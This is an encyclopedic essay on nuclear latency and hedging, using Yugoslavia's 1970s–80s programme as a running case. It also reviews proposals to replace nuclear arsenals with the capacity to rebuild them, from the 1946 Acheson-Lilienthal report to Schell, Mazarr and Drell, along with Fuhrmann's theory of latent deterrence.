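# Nuclear hedging, virtual arsenals and latency as a deterrent

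## What it means to be able to build a bomb without having one

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. A country with reactors, uranium plants and trained physicists may never want a bomb, but its neighbours know that it could make one, and some governments have tried to use that knowledge to their advantage. Latent deterrence is the attempt to discourage an attack or other hostile act with the prospect of weapons that do not yet exist. Some disarmament proposals would extend this idea to the nuclear powers, which would dismantle their arsenals and rely on their ability to rebuild them.

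General Ivan Kukoč, a senior commander and member of the ruling party's leadership in communist Yugoslavia, made a threat of this kind in March 1977. He said that Yugoslavia's industrial and research capacity could now basically meet the needs of its armed forces, and that whether it would have to start producing an atomic bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, interprets this as a clear attempt to influence other countries by warning that an attack on Yugoslavia would lead to a Yugoslav bomb and a third world war, both of which they could avoid by keeping the peace. A contributor to the New York Review of Books similarly wrote at the time that a Yugoslav general thought his country might need nuclear weapons to stop a world war from starting in the Balkans.

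Other accounts of the remark differ. The extract in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Yugoslavia Nuclear Chronology* (2008) comes from an interview with the weekly magazine *NIN*, in which Kukoč complains about the monopoly that the "so-called club of nuclear power" wanted to establish. On that reading, he was pressing the nuclear powers to share their technology, and fear of invasion had little to do with it. Koch (1997), in *Yugoslavia's Nuclear Legacy*, reports both motives: resentment at discrimination in the civil nuclear field, and a belief among some officers that nuclear weapons would deter the Soviet Union. The Yugoslavs did fear invasion, and the Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia's Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s* traces that fear from Tito's break with Stalin in 1948 to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, after which they thought they might be next.

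### From uranium to a weapon

To make a nuclear weapon, a state needs fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and a means of carrying the device to a target.

Bomb material is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes are nearly identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass, now usually by spinning uranium gas in long series of centrifuges. The same centrifuges can produce the uranium that most power reactors use, which is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and the roughly 90 percent material that weapons designers prefer.

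Plutonium forms in reactors when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is easier than separating isotopes, but used fuel is so radioactive that the operators must work by remote control, behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing also has a civil purpose, since plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel.

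Building the device is a separate engineering task. In the type Yugoslavia chose, a shell of conventional explosive squeezes a plutonium core, and a neutron source starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Delivering the warhead requires an aircraft or missile that can carry it and set it off on target.

Producing the bomb material is usually the slowest part of building a bomb. The material does not occur in usable form in nature, and *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes the move from a pilot plant to near-industrial scale as challenging, costly and risky. Yugoslavia's secret programme in the 1980s shows how much larger this task can be than work on the warhead. *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000), which draws on Miljanic and Slaus's experience inside the country's nuclear programmes, describes two parallel efforts. Program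 A dealt with the warhead, and its neutron-source team in Zagreb had fewer than ten people, only two of whom knew what the source was for. Program B, officially civilian, had to supply the bomb material, which required a plutonium-producing reactor, heavy water, uranium metal and a bigger reprocessing plant. Planners put the wider fuel-cycle effort, of which Program B was a large part, at about $95 million and 220 researcher-years of work annually. A reactor and a reprocessing plant are harder to hide than a team of ten, so the civil power programme served as their cover story.

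The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, conservatively estimates that a first weapon requires 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Analysts commonly measure how close a state is to a bomb by how long it would need to produce either amount. Kukoč's threat was weak by that measure. Vinča, the nuclear institute outside Belgrade, had run a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant since 1966, but officials there later told reporters that they had separated only a few grams of plutonium, roughly a thousandth of the IAEA's figure. As far as Koch could establish, enrichment work never got beyond research.

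The one shortcut was reactor fuel enriched to 80 percent, which the Soviet Union supplied to Vinča after 1976. Two decades later, 48.2 kilograms of it were still there, unused. That is nearly twice the IAEA's figure, and the country could not have made the fuel itself. But the fuel was under IAEA inspection, so a government that took it for a bomb would have risked early discovery.

The amount of uranium a state holds is convenient to measure but can mislead as a guide to how close it is to a bomb, because the state may be far ahead on uranium and behind on the warhead, or the reverse. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. People inside a programme don't always know how close they are either. According to Levite and Dalton, Iraqi scientists seem to have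 promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material and related activities, but no international body is responsible for monitoring work on warheads or missiles.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Latency, in the broad sense, is a country's ability to build nuclear weapons. Hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping the option to build them fairly quickly while putting off the decision to do so. Writers often confuse matters by using the two terms interchangeably. The term "hedging" goes back to Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002), which sought to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters of the 1960s expected had never appeared. Part of his answer was that many governments had neither pursued the bomb nor given it up. Levite treated hedging as a distinct national strategy between pursuing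 nuclear weapons and rolling back a weapons programme.

A threshold state is one that could build a weapon within weeks or months of deciding to. Levite and Dalton estimate that such a state would need roughly three to six months from the decision to a first explosive device, and that ordinary hedgers would need more than six. In their view, a state that has already made its bomb cores and weapon components has passed the threshold, even if it keeps the parts in separate buildings. India and Pakistan were in that position during the 1990s, hours or days from a working bomb.

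Breakout is a dash from latent capacity to a weapon, in the open or at least in view of foreign intelligence. The word also covers a dash out of a disarmament agreement. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, separates breakout from two quieter routes. A state can "sneak out" by making bomb material in a plant hidden from inspectors, or "creep out" by gradually adding to the material it produces under inspection until it can quickly build a weapon.

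Levite and Dalton define a threshold state by its intentions as well as by how quickly it could build a bomb. Japan has reprocessed plutonium since the 1970s, and they think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they see little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option. They therefore reserve the word "latency" for capacity that a country accumulates without meaning to create such an option, usually through a peaceful power programme. Fuhrmann is less concerned with intention. He cites a 1999 US military intelligence estimate that Japan could have a crude device within a year, and suggests that China and North Korea might be wise to act cautiously toward a country with that capacity, whatever it plans to do.

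The distinction between capacity that comes with civil industry and capacity that a government keeps on purpose is sound, but outsiders have trouble applying it because the plants look the same. In June 1974, weeks after India's first nuclear test, Yugoslav officers summoned the heads of the country's nuclear institutes to a secret meeting and told them to use an expanded nuclear power programme as cover for a weapons effort. Yugoslavia had forsworn nuclear weapons four years earlier, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign governments at the time would have had to guess what the power programme was for. Even in 1997, Koch, working from open sources, found too little evidence to speak of a serious weapons programme. Potter and colleagues published the insiders' account in 2000.

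### What a threat needs

Deterrence means trying to dissuade someone from an action by changing what they expect to gain or lose by it. Fuhrmann gives three requirements. The defender must be able to hurt the challenger or frustrate its plans. There must be some chance that the defender would do so. And the challenger must believe it won't be punished if it holds back. Deterrence theorists have tended to leave this last requirement, assurance, unstated, but the economist Thomas Schelling recognized that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it also means "And if you stop I won't."

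The three requirements fit into a single inequality. Let *B* be what the challenger would gain by attacking and *C* the cost of the punishment. Let *p* be the probability of punishment if it attacks, and *q* the probability that the same punishment comes anyway. Attacking is then worth *B* − *pC*, and holding back is worth −*qC*, so the threat deters when

*B* < (*p* − *q*)*C*.

Suppose a challenger would gain 10 by defying a threat, would lose 100 if punished, and sees a 20 percent chance of punishment if it goes ahead. If restraint brings complete safety, the threat works, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain. An unlikely punishment can therefore deter if it is severe enough. But if the challenger sees a 15 percent chance of punishment even when it shows restraint, defiance adds only 5 to its expected loss and the threat fails, although the defender is as strong and determined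 as before.

Hardly anyone expects a state with a finished arsenal to launch an unprovoked nuclear strike in peacetime, so *q* is close to zero for such a state, and theorists could concentrate on means and will. A state that threatens to *build* weapons is in a harder position, because its rivals may suspect it will build them regardless.

The force of Kukoč's warning depended on what a challenger believed, and outsiders overestimated Yugoslavia's ability to build a bomb. A Mitre Corporation study released in January 1977 listed it with Israel, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan as an "insecure" threshold state, one with both the technical capability and a security motive to consider the bomb. Joseph Nye, a nonproliferation expert in the Carter administration, told Congress that the list was reasonable. Kukoč also implied that Yugoslavia would stay unarmed if others behaved well, but the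 order to develop nuclear weapons was by then almost three years old. A Soviet leader who knew of that order had no reason to think that leaving Yugoslavia alone would keep it from arming. In practice, Yugoslavia came close to keeping the implied promise because it put so little money and effort into the work before 1982.

Threats can also deter by either punishment or denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in response, as when Barack Obama warned Syria in 2012 of "enormous consequences" if it used chemical weapons. Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, as France's Maginot Line was meant to do and as Israel's Iron Dome does by intercepting rockets. In the inequality, denial shrinks *B* and punishment enlarges *C*. Nuclear weapons can serve either purpose. In 1975 an article in the Yugoslav party newspaper *Borba* described a form of denial in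 which cheap "mini-nuclear" weapons would destroy an invader's units and headquarters. A bomb that has not been built is poorly suited to denial, because a fast-moving army may win before the first device is ready, so latent deterrence relies mostly on punishment.

A deterrent threat is meant to keep things as they are, while a compellent threat is meant to change them. Of the two readings of Kukoč, "Attack us and we will build a bomb" is deterrence and "Open up your club or we will build a bomb" is compellence. To comply with a compellent threat, a government has to do something visible and possibly humiliating, whereas a deterred government need only do nothing. The distinction blurs in practice. Fuhrmann notes that some of the things states seek with their nuclear potential, such as the stationing of American troops, have elements of both.

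### One unarmed state, or a disarmed world

In 1977 Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons, and the enemy it feared most had thousands. Most of the history of latent deterrence involves this kind of imbalance. While the state without weapons builds them, its opponent can keep threatening nuclear war or bomb the plants, and may have allies and a treaty to support its objections.

The other setting, which has never existed, is a world where every state has given up its nuclear weapons but some or all keep the means of reconstitution, that is, of rebuilding them. Jonathan Schell proposed something like this in 1984, and Michael Mazarr proposed a milder version in 1997. The main act to deter would be cheating. If a state secretly rebuilt its weapons, or had hidden a few, the others would rebuild in reply. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, adds a distinction that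 parallels the one between hedging and mere latency. He uses "Tier One" for a policy of deliberately maintaining the capacity to rebuild, for deterrence, after abolition. A disarmed country that simply kept running nuclear power stations would also retain some option to rebuild, but as a by-product, without any plan to use it.

Many disputes about latent deterrence arise because people apply arguments about a world without nuclear weapons to today's world, where some states have them, or the reverse. The fear that two rivals will race to rebuild in a crisis is a serious objection to a disarmed world, but it did not apply to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb. When an armed state bombs an unarmed state's nuclear plants, the attack is strong evidence about the risks of hedging today. It is weaker evidence about a world in which the attacker also has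 only plants and third countries could start rebuilding the next day. Supporters of latent deterrence can make the same mistake when they cite Japan, which has had a large latent capacity for decades without being attacked. American nuclear weapons also protect Japan, so its experience is limited evidence about how safe a world without arsenals would be.

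## Proposals to replace arsenals with the capacity to rebuild them

Inspectors might catch a government that broke a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but there is no world government to punish it. Several proposals, the oldest from 1946, leave the response to the other signatories, who would build bombs of their own. The proposals differ in how much of an arsenal states would dismantle and how quickly they could rebuild it.

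### The plan of 1946

Five consultants to the US State Department made the first such proposal. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that no nation should own atomic weapons, bomb material or the plants that make it. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the plants, the material and the uranium supply. Nations would keep safer activities, such as reactors running on fuel unsuitable for bombs. Most writers call the report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who directed the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

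Any country that hosted the Authority's plants could use its army to seize them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than symbolic. They proposed spreading similar plants among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. The choice of countries for the dangerous plants would depend on strategic balance, although each host could choose the site and use the electricity.

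The consultants estimated that a government that seized its plants would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. They wanted to keep that interval long by keeping stocks of bomb material small and, where practicable, diluted. Because other governments would see the seizure immediately, they could start work on their own weapons at about the same time.

But this balance was years away. In 1946 the United States had all the weapons and most of the plants, and the consultants conceded that other nations' only protection was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. They also assured their American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have plants on its soil and would be in a favourable position. This advantage helped the plan's case in Washington but hurt it in Moscow. The United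 States took a version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations later that year, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

### Schell's weaponless deterrence

According to Ford, strategists largely forgot the idea during the arms race that followed the first Soviet test in 1949. The American journalist Jonathan Schell revived it in 1984 in *The Abolition*. The historian Martin J. Sherwin explains in a Library of America interview that Schell wrote the book in reply to readers who had complained that his previous one described nuclear war without offering a way to get rid of the weapons.

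Schell thought abolition was possible without a world government to enforce it, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. People usually hold that fact against disarmament, since a cheater could always use the knowledge, but the countries it threatened could use it too. If one country suddenly built an arsenal, they would build theirs, and the world would return to something like the balance of the Cold War. In Schell's phrase, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." The cheater would have gone to great trouble and risk for no lasting advantage.

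The capacity to produce weapons matters much more than the scientific knowledge behind them. Yugoslavia had the physics and a warhead team in the 1980s but still lacked the plutonium. Schell took this into account by proposing a treaty that would allow governments to prepare for manufacture and would regulate how ready they could be. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton describe what the former nuclear powers would keep: stockpiles of bomb material, trained workers, and plants that could produce weapons in perhaps weeks. Inspectors would check that the plants were idle.

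Herman Kahn, a strategist notorious for his readiness to plan for nuclear war, supported part of this argument. He wrote, also in 1984, that a country able to mobilise its industry quickly could prevent others from gaining by cheating on an arms treaty. He did not think this would make complete disarmament workable, because he feared the race to rearm, as did Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

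Some of Schell's natural allies disliked the book for keeping deterrence at all. McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*, a review for the *Peace Calendar*, suspected that Schell had chosen an approach military planners would accept because it was already familiar to them. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books objected to his wish to "freeze the status quo" and asked whose status quo it was. Schell wanted abolition to work between enemies who had not yet settled their quarrels. That makes his plan less utopian than most, but it also means the quarrels would remain when a state considered cheating.

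### Days, weeks or months

In 1993 a study for the US Air Force by RAND, a research organisation, proposed "virtual abolition". The major powers would still keep a small number of finished weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands, along with enough productive capacity to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. An international body with intrusive powers would carry out inspections and enforce the limits. The spare capacity was meant to make governments comfortable with very small arsenals, whereas Schell had intended such capacity to protect a world with no nuclear weapons.

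Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals" in a 1995 article and a book he edited in 1997. States would take every weapon out of service by partly dismantling it, for example by removing the warhead from its missile. They would keep the warheads, missiles, guidance sets and bomb material, and could assemble a few dozen weapons in days or weeks. By Levite and Dalton's standard, every country in Mazarr's scheme would still be past the nuclear threshold. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, likewise saw very little difference in 1993 between assembled weapons and weapons that India or Pakistan could assemble within a few days.

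The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz came closer to Schell in 2010. They imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which some states could rebuild them, using plants dispersed in deep tunnels so that the plants would survive an attack. Countries without such plants could ally with a former nuclear power that had them. Drell described the underlying idea in Physics Today (2010). Disarmament would reduce the number of weapons and then lengthen the time between a government's decision to launch one and the launch itself, from minutes today to "months or longer".

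| Proposal | What states keep | Time to rebuild | Reply to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' plan, 1946 | No national plants; internationally owned ones on their soil | A year or more for a useful number | Others take over the plants on their own territory |
| Schell, 1984 | Bomb material, plants, trained workers | Perhaps weeks | Others rebuild in kind |
| RAND, 1993 | A few weapons and a large production capacity | Months, for hundreds or up to 2,000 | Others expand the arsenals they have |
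| Mazarr, 1995 and 1997 | Warheads and missiles, stored apart | Days or weeks, for a few dozen | Others reassemble |
| Drell and Jeanloz, 2010 | Protected production capacity | Months or longer | Others rebuild, for allies as well as themselves |

The rebuilding time matters because a cheater could exploit the period when it alone had weapons. Suppose the other states need *r* weeks to rebuild and discover the cheating *w* weeks before the cheater's first weapon is ready. The cheater then has a monopoly for *r* − *w* weeks, or none if *w* is at least *r*. Under the 1946 plan, an open seizure makes *r* and *w* roughly equal, so the cheater gains little or no monopoly. A bomb hidden since before the treaty is a harder case, because *w* is zero and the monopoly lasts for the whole rebuilding time, which is days in Mazarr's proposal and months in Drell's. Under the RAND scheme, the cheater never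 has a monopoly because the other states keep a few weapons.

A slow design therefore requires more of its inspectors. Drell lists what they would need, including satellites and other national means of surveillance, data exchanges, site visits, seals on equipment and continuous monitoring of factory gates. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, doubts that any of these measures could establish whether a country had hidden bombs. The nuclear powers have produced weapons material for decades, and he believes that thousands of weapons' worth of it probably cannot now be reliably accounted for. Most of this missing material is probably just lost in the crevices of old buildings or in the environment. But a government that entered the treaty intending to cheat could use the same poor records to hide a real stockpile.

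Drell and Jeanloz take some encouragement from the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which exists even though civilian laboratories everywhere have much of the relevant technology. The treaty is a poor precedent because, as Ford points out, it has no system of verification or enforcement, and some of its members have quietly kept weapons programmes. Drell and Jeanloz themselves say it is not yet clear that a world without nuclear weapons would be stable.

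### What missile defences would do

A defence that could shoot down ten missiles might matter a great deal against a state that cheated and had eight, though it would hardly have mattered against the arsenals of the Cold War.

Schell argued in *The Abolition* that a cheater's force would be small and untested because it had to be built in secret, while the defences against it could be large, open and thoroughly tested. Keith Payne, a longtime advocate of missile defence, added that defences could protect the plants where the cheater's victims would rebuild their arsenals. The Bush administration adopted a similar position in 2007. Ford, then its special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, said that defences would make an illegal bomb less useful and give governments more time to respond. He thought they would need it, given how slowly they had dealt with Iran and North Korea.

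But the cheater may have defences too. Michael Brown, writing in Mazarr's 1997 volume, worried that the states responding to a violation would at first have only a handful of weapons, all of which the violator might stop. He suggested that the treaty might have to ban defences.

Suppose every country can intercept ten missiles. Schell's point is that a cheater with eight hidden weapons can't hit its victim. Brown's is that if the victim then rebuilds eight weapons, it can't hit the cheater either. Interceptors therefore reduce both what a country can gain by cheating and the retaliation it would face. A treaty would have trouble allowing interceptors only to the victim, because nobody knows in advance which country will cheat.

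Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, has suggested a way around this. The treaty could limit each country's defences to well below the number of missiles that all the others could field together. If five countries each rebuilt eight weapons, they would have forty to set against the cheater's ten interceptors. This would deter the cheater only if it believed that all five would rearm and then act together, and some of them may have no quarrel with it. Without such an alliance, each country would have to plan for a larger rebuilt arsenal and keep more idle plants, at greater expense. Payne concedes that unequal defences could make the treaty harder to reach. The case for defences is strongest against a cheater with a few hidden bombs and poor defences of its own, and much weaker against a large and technically advanced country.

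### Whether virtual arsenals should be permanent

In *The Importance of Framework Conditions*, Müller objects mainly to virtual arsenals as the final form of disarmament and would accept them only as a transition. He is willing to reach abolition by stages, one of which leaves each nuclear power with about a hundred weapons. But he expects the people who run a virtual arsenal, whom he calls "arsenal-keepers", to resist giving up the last of the capacity because their jobs and budgets depend on it. He also thinks that governments which plan every day to rebuild will go on believing that nuclear war is possible at any time.

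Many countries without nuclear weapons want disarmament partly to end the advantage of the nuclear powers, and Perkovich and Acton doubt that they would think it fair for the same few states to keep the ability to rebuild their weapons. Some also hope that disarmament would make it harder for the United States to intervene abroad.

The usual answer is that some capacity to rebuild will exist under any treaty. The diplomat Achilles Zaluar argues that every advanced industrial country will retain at least a theoretical ability to make nuclear weapons. According to a chapter in Mazarr's book, by 1997 perhaps 40 countries had the technical ability and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Governments can dismantle a plant, but they can't remove its engineers' knowledge without what Perkovich and Acton call gross violations of human rights.

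This only partly answers Müller's objection. He objects to governments deliberately keeping the capacity, with a staff of arsenal-keepers and a store of bomb material, which the spread of nuclear power does not oblige them to do. The knowledge is also somewhat less permanent than Schell supposed. Perkovich and Acton note that much of the skill belongs to experienced workers and could be lost when they die if nobody trained replacements.

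Supporters' better reply is that the nuclear powers won't disarm unless they can rearm. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, observes that virtual abolition appeals to the same idea of self-help that sceptics use against disarmament, in which each state looks after its own security and need not trust the others. Ford gives a historical example in New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, crediting the reserve of warheads that the United States kept after the Cold War with helping it to dismantle thousands of others. Perkovich and Acton expect the nuclear powers to insist on virtual arsenals at least for some time, and think other countries might tolerate them for a limited period as a further step towards disarmament.

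Müller could agree to that, but how the period would end remains in dispute. Nobody in the debate has a convincing way to make a government give up an option it demanded as a condition of disarming. Schell moved in Müller's direction in *The Power of Abolition*, where he wanted the effort to continue "below zero" after the last weapon was gone and to finish with a law making possession a crime against humanity. Yet he also wrote that if a country such as Russia broke the agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Even a world well below zero would therefore ultimately rely on some country's ability to build a bomb.

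### A bomb against tanks

These designs all assume that a cheater wants an advantage it would lose if other countries rebuilt their bombs. That is true of a government hoping to bully its unarmed neighbours. But Ford points out that a government might instead want nuclear weapons because a rival has a much stronger conventional army. If it cheats and everyone else rearms, it still has what it wanted, because the rival can no longer invade without risking a nuclear reply. It may well prefer a world of nuclear arsenals to one in which it is permanently vulnerable to the rival's army.

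Ford later sharpened this into a charge of "basic incoherence". He argues that anyone who thinks a disarmed world must deter cheating has admitted that nuclear weapons are useful for something besides countering other nuclear weapons. A state that wants them for such a purpose, he says, will not care that others can build them too. This second step goes too far, because one such purpose is blackmailing an unarmed country, which the victim can defeat by rebuilding its own weapons. His argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that virtual arsenals deter states seeking a nuclear monopoly but not those seeking an equaliser. Ford accepts that a scheme might still do more good than harm despite this gap.

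The gap is still large, because weak states would have new reasons to worry after abolition. A bomb that takes weeks to build may come too late. States that had relied on a powerful ally's nuclear weapons would have to wonder whether that ally would restart production over a local war, knowing that other countries might do the same. By 2011 Ford had become less optimistic about replacing real arsenals with virtual ones, though he still favoured using productive capacity to help the nuclear powers manage with fewer weapons.

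### Disarmament writers in 2025 and 2026

Recent writing on disarmament treats the security of weaker states as one of the main problems. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, complain that people who demand abolition often don't explain how weaker nations could be confident that stronger ones would leave them alone. They ask how Pakistan would feel about India, and how Estonians would feel about a NATO without nuclear weapons facing Russia. The ability to build bombs only partly answers either question, for the reasons Ford gives.

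Perkovich and colleagues see little political hope of abolishing nuclear weapons at present. They want governments to stabilise existing deterrence, by cutting excessive arsenals and limiting missile defences, and to pursue disarmament once relations have improved. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, describes a lasting tension among disarmament supporters between those who focus on the weapons and those who focus on the political conditions that make leaders want them. Perkovich and colleagues belong to the second group. Virtual arsenals were an attempt to get rid of the weapons while those conditions stayed bad, so a writer who thinks politics must come first will find them less useful.

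Conditions for these proposals have also become less favourable. When Drell wrote in 2010, the United States and Russia had just signed New START, a treaty limiting their deployed long-range weapons. That treaty has expired, and China is expanding its arsenal faster than ever. Meanwhile, scholars who study countries that have never had the bomb have become more interested in deterrence without weapons. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, published in August, Fuhrmann (2026) returned to his argument that such countries can gain some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a bomb.

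## Three threats an unarmed state can make

In 1977, Kukoč combined two threats when he warned that an attack on Yugoslavia would lead to a Yugoslav bomb and then to a world war. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, separates the two and adds a third. In what he calls deterrence by proliferation, a state without nuclear weapons threatens to build them if attacked. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build a bomb and use it later in the same conflict. In deterrence by doubt, it leaves the attacker unsure whether it already has a bomb. A single speech or enrichment plant may convey all three threats, but they hurt the attacker in different ways and fail for different reasons.

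### The threat to build

An unarmed state can punish an attacker by building a bomb, even if it never uses it, because the attacker must then live with a nuclear-armed opponent. The attacker can no longer easily consider an invasion like the American one of Iraq in 2003, and it faces some risk of an accidental launch. Its leader may also take the blame at home, as George W. Bush did in 2008 when Barack Obama accused his administration of fuelling North Korea's nuclear programme. Politicians do see proliferation as a form of retaliation. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, Senator Lindsey Graham thought Iran's most likely response was "a race for a bomb".

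Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, used this threat in 1961 to discourage Israel from building nuclear weapons. He said that if Israel built them, Egypt would secure them too, "at any costs", implying that Egypt would do without them if Israel did. Israel went ahead and probably assembled its first bomb in 1967, but Egypt has never built one.

In 1974 Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, reportedly said that his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think". Some Western newspapers took this as an announcement, but Richard Helms, the American ambassador in Tehran, thought the Shah was warning that Iran would have to respond if countries such as Israel or Egypt acquired nuclear weapons. The Shah also said that if every country tried to arm itself, Iran's interest might require it to do the same, which supports Helms's reading. But a rival that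 read him as the newspapers did would have had no reason to hold back, because it would have expected Iran to arm anyway. Some governments make the same threat to a protector, hoping for more protection.

### The threat to build and then strike

Deterrence by delayed attack works like ordinary nuclear deterrence, except that the state must build its weapons before it can use them. The delay may not matter much, because even states with finished arsenals tend to consider using them late, when a war is going badly. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before Richard Nixon put nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, which Fuhrmann counts as the first real American attempt to bring nuclear weapons into that war. A threshold state would have had ample time to build a bomb in those four years. Schell's plan for a disarmed world also relied on this kind of deterrence,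 but there the attacker would have had to build its weapons too.

Japan is the usual example. An unnamed official in its defence ministry said that if a North Korean missile hit Japan, even without a nuclear warhead, "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin". Fuhrmann reports that two former defence ministers have also described the country's nuclear capacity as a deterrent. The official spoke only of building weapons, which is the milder threat, but North Korea would have to consider what Japan might do with them if the fighting continued.

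### The bomb that may already exist

Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and immediately ordered a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear device by April 1991. The American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January. As its armies prepared to advance, their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a bomb to use against them. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that Saddam's nuclear drive had hung "like a specter over the desert". The ground war began on 24 February and ended four days later, weeks before the April deadline.

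For Fuhrmann, the episode illustrates how a state can use its nuclear capacity in world politics without ever having a bomb. It worried the generals but did not deter the coalition from attacking. According to the Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam*, Saddam believed that his weapons of mass destruction had kept the Americans from going on to Baghdad. That term covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. PBS (2004), summarising the findings of the American weapons investigator Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had deployed such weapons in 1991, with orders to use them if necessary to protect Baghdad. Even if Saddam was right, then, the Americans were deterred by an arsenal he already had.

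Israel does not count as a case of deterrence by doubt in this theory, because virtually everyone knows that it has nuclear weapons. Its government has never confirmed this, but other countries have treated it as a nuclear power for decades.

### Delay, cost and provocation

Because an unarmed defender needs time to build a bomb, an attacker can hope to escape punishment. The attacker might win the war first. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month, and probably no unarmed country today could build a bomb quickly enough to affect a war like that. Longer wars can raise the same problem, since an attacker can spend four years conquering a country that is five years from a bomb. An attacker might also stop the weapons programme after the war, with sanctions, economic aid or more bombing.

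Even an attacker who expects a threat to be carried out will care less about harm that is far off. Criminologists have found that a prison sentence deters less when it comes long after the crime. Delay most weakens a threat merely to build weapons, because the harm is moderate to begin with and the leader responsible for the attack may have left office before it arrives. It weakens the threat of a nuclear strike less, because a strike in a year's time would still be a catastrophe. Delay matters least when the threat rests on doubt about whether the state is really unarmed, since an attacker who thinks the bomb may already exist can't count on any delay.

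A state that carries out the threat and rushes to build a bomb also has to pay for it, may face sanctions, and may lose the goodwill of countries it depends on. It can do this only once, because it can't threaten to arm after it has armed, and states rarely give up nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself. An attacker who knows this may expect the defender to tolerate a small injury rather than build a bomb.

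Finally, the threat may provoke what it is meant to prevent. A rival that sees enrichment plants going up may expect a bomb and either attack first or build its own. It may even use force over an unrelated quarrel, such as a disputed border, because it expects to bargain from a weaker position later. The danger is greatest with deterrence by doubt, which works only if the rival suspects the state has already armed.

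### Known plants and Quinlan's objection

In Fuhrmann's theory, a state can reduce these problems if rivals know it has enrichment or reprocessing plants, if it has a lot at stake, and if it visibly refrains from building a bomb.

A working centrifuge plant shortens the time a country would need to build a bomb. Only seven of the eighteen countries that have tried to develop centrifuges have succeeded, and those seven took fifteen years on average to build a large plant. A country with a working plant has usually also spread its nuclear work over many sites, which makes the country harder to disarm with a single raid. But a plant can deter other countries only if they know about it. In the early 2000s, before their country's first nuclear test, North Korean officials showed a jar of plutonium to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They told his group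 of American visitors that it had now seen "our deterrent", although the group had seen no weapon.

Sir Michael Quinlan, a strategist and former official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, doubted that leaders would think far enough ahead to be deterred by such threats. He wrote in 2007 that the idea assumes "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" on which it would be imprudent to rely. A leader considering an attack on a threshold state must foresee that a country he thinks of as non-nuclear could build nuclear weapons during the war and then use them, whereas a leader considering an attack on a nuclear power need only foresee that it might use the weapons it has.

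*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that when a state builds a plant that can make bomb material, other governments consider the possibility that it will build a bomb, and they take that possibility seriously because the state spends and risks a lot to build the plant. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted Seoul to understand that its whole security and political relationship with the United States was at stake. A government willing to risk that probably does want the option of a bomb. A speech is weaker evidence, because any government can make one.

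To support this, Fuhrmann compares Belgium and Argentina, which were about equally far from a bomb in the early 1980s. Belgium might even have been able to build one first. But it had stopped reprocessing in 1974, and he finds no sign that other governments worried about a Belgian bomb. They did worry about Argentina, which was working on bomb material. The comparison is imperfect because Belgium was a settled member of NATO, while Argentina fought a war with Britain in 1982. It still suggests that foreign governments notice active plants, but it is weaker evidence that a leader about to attack would stop to think about them.

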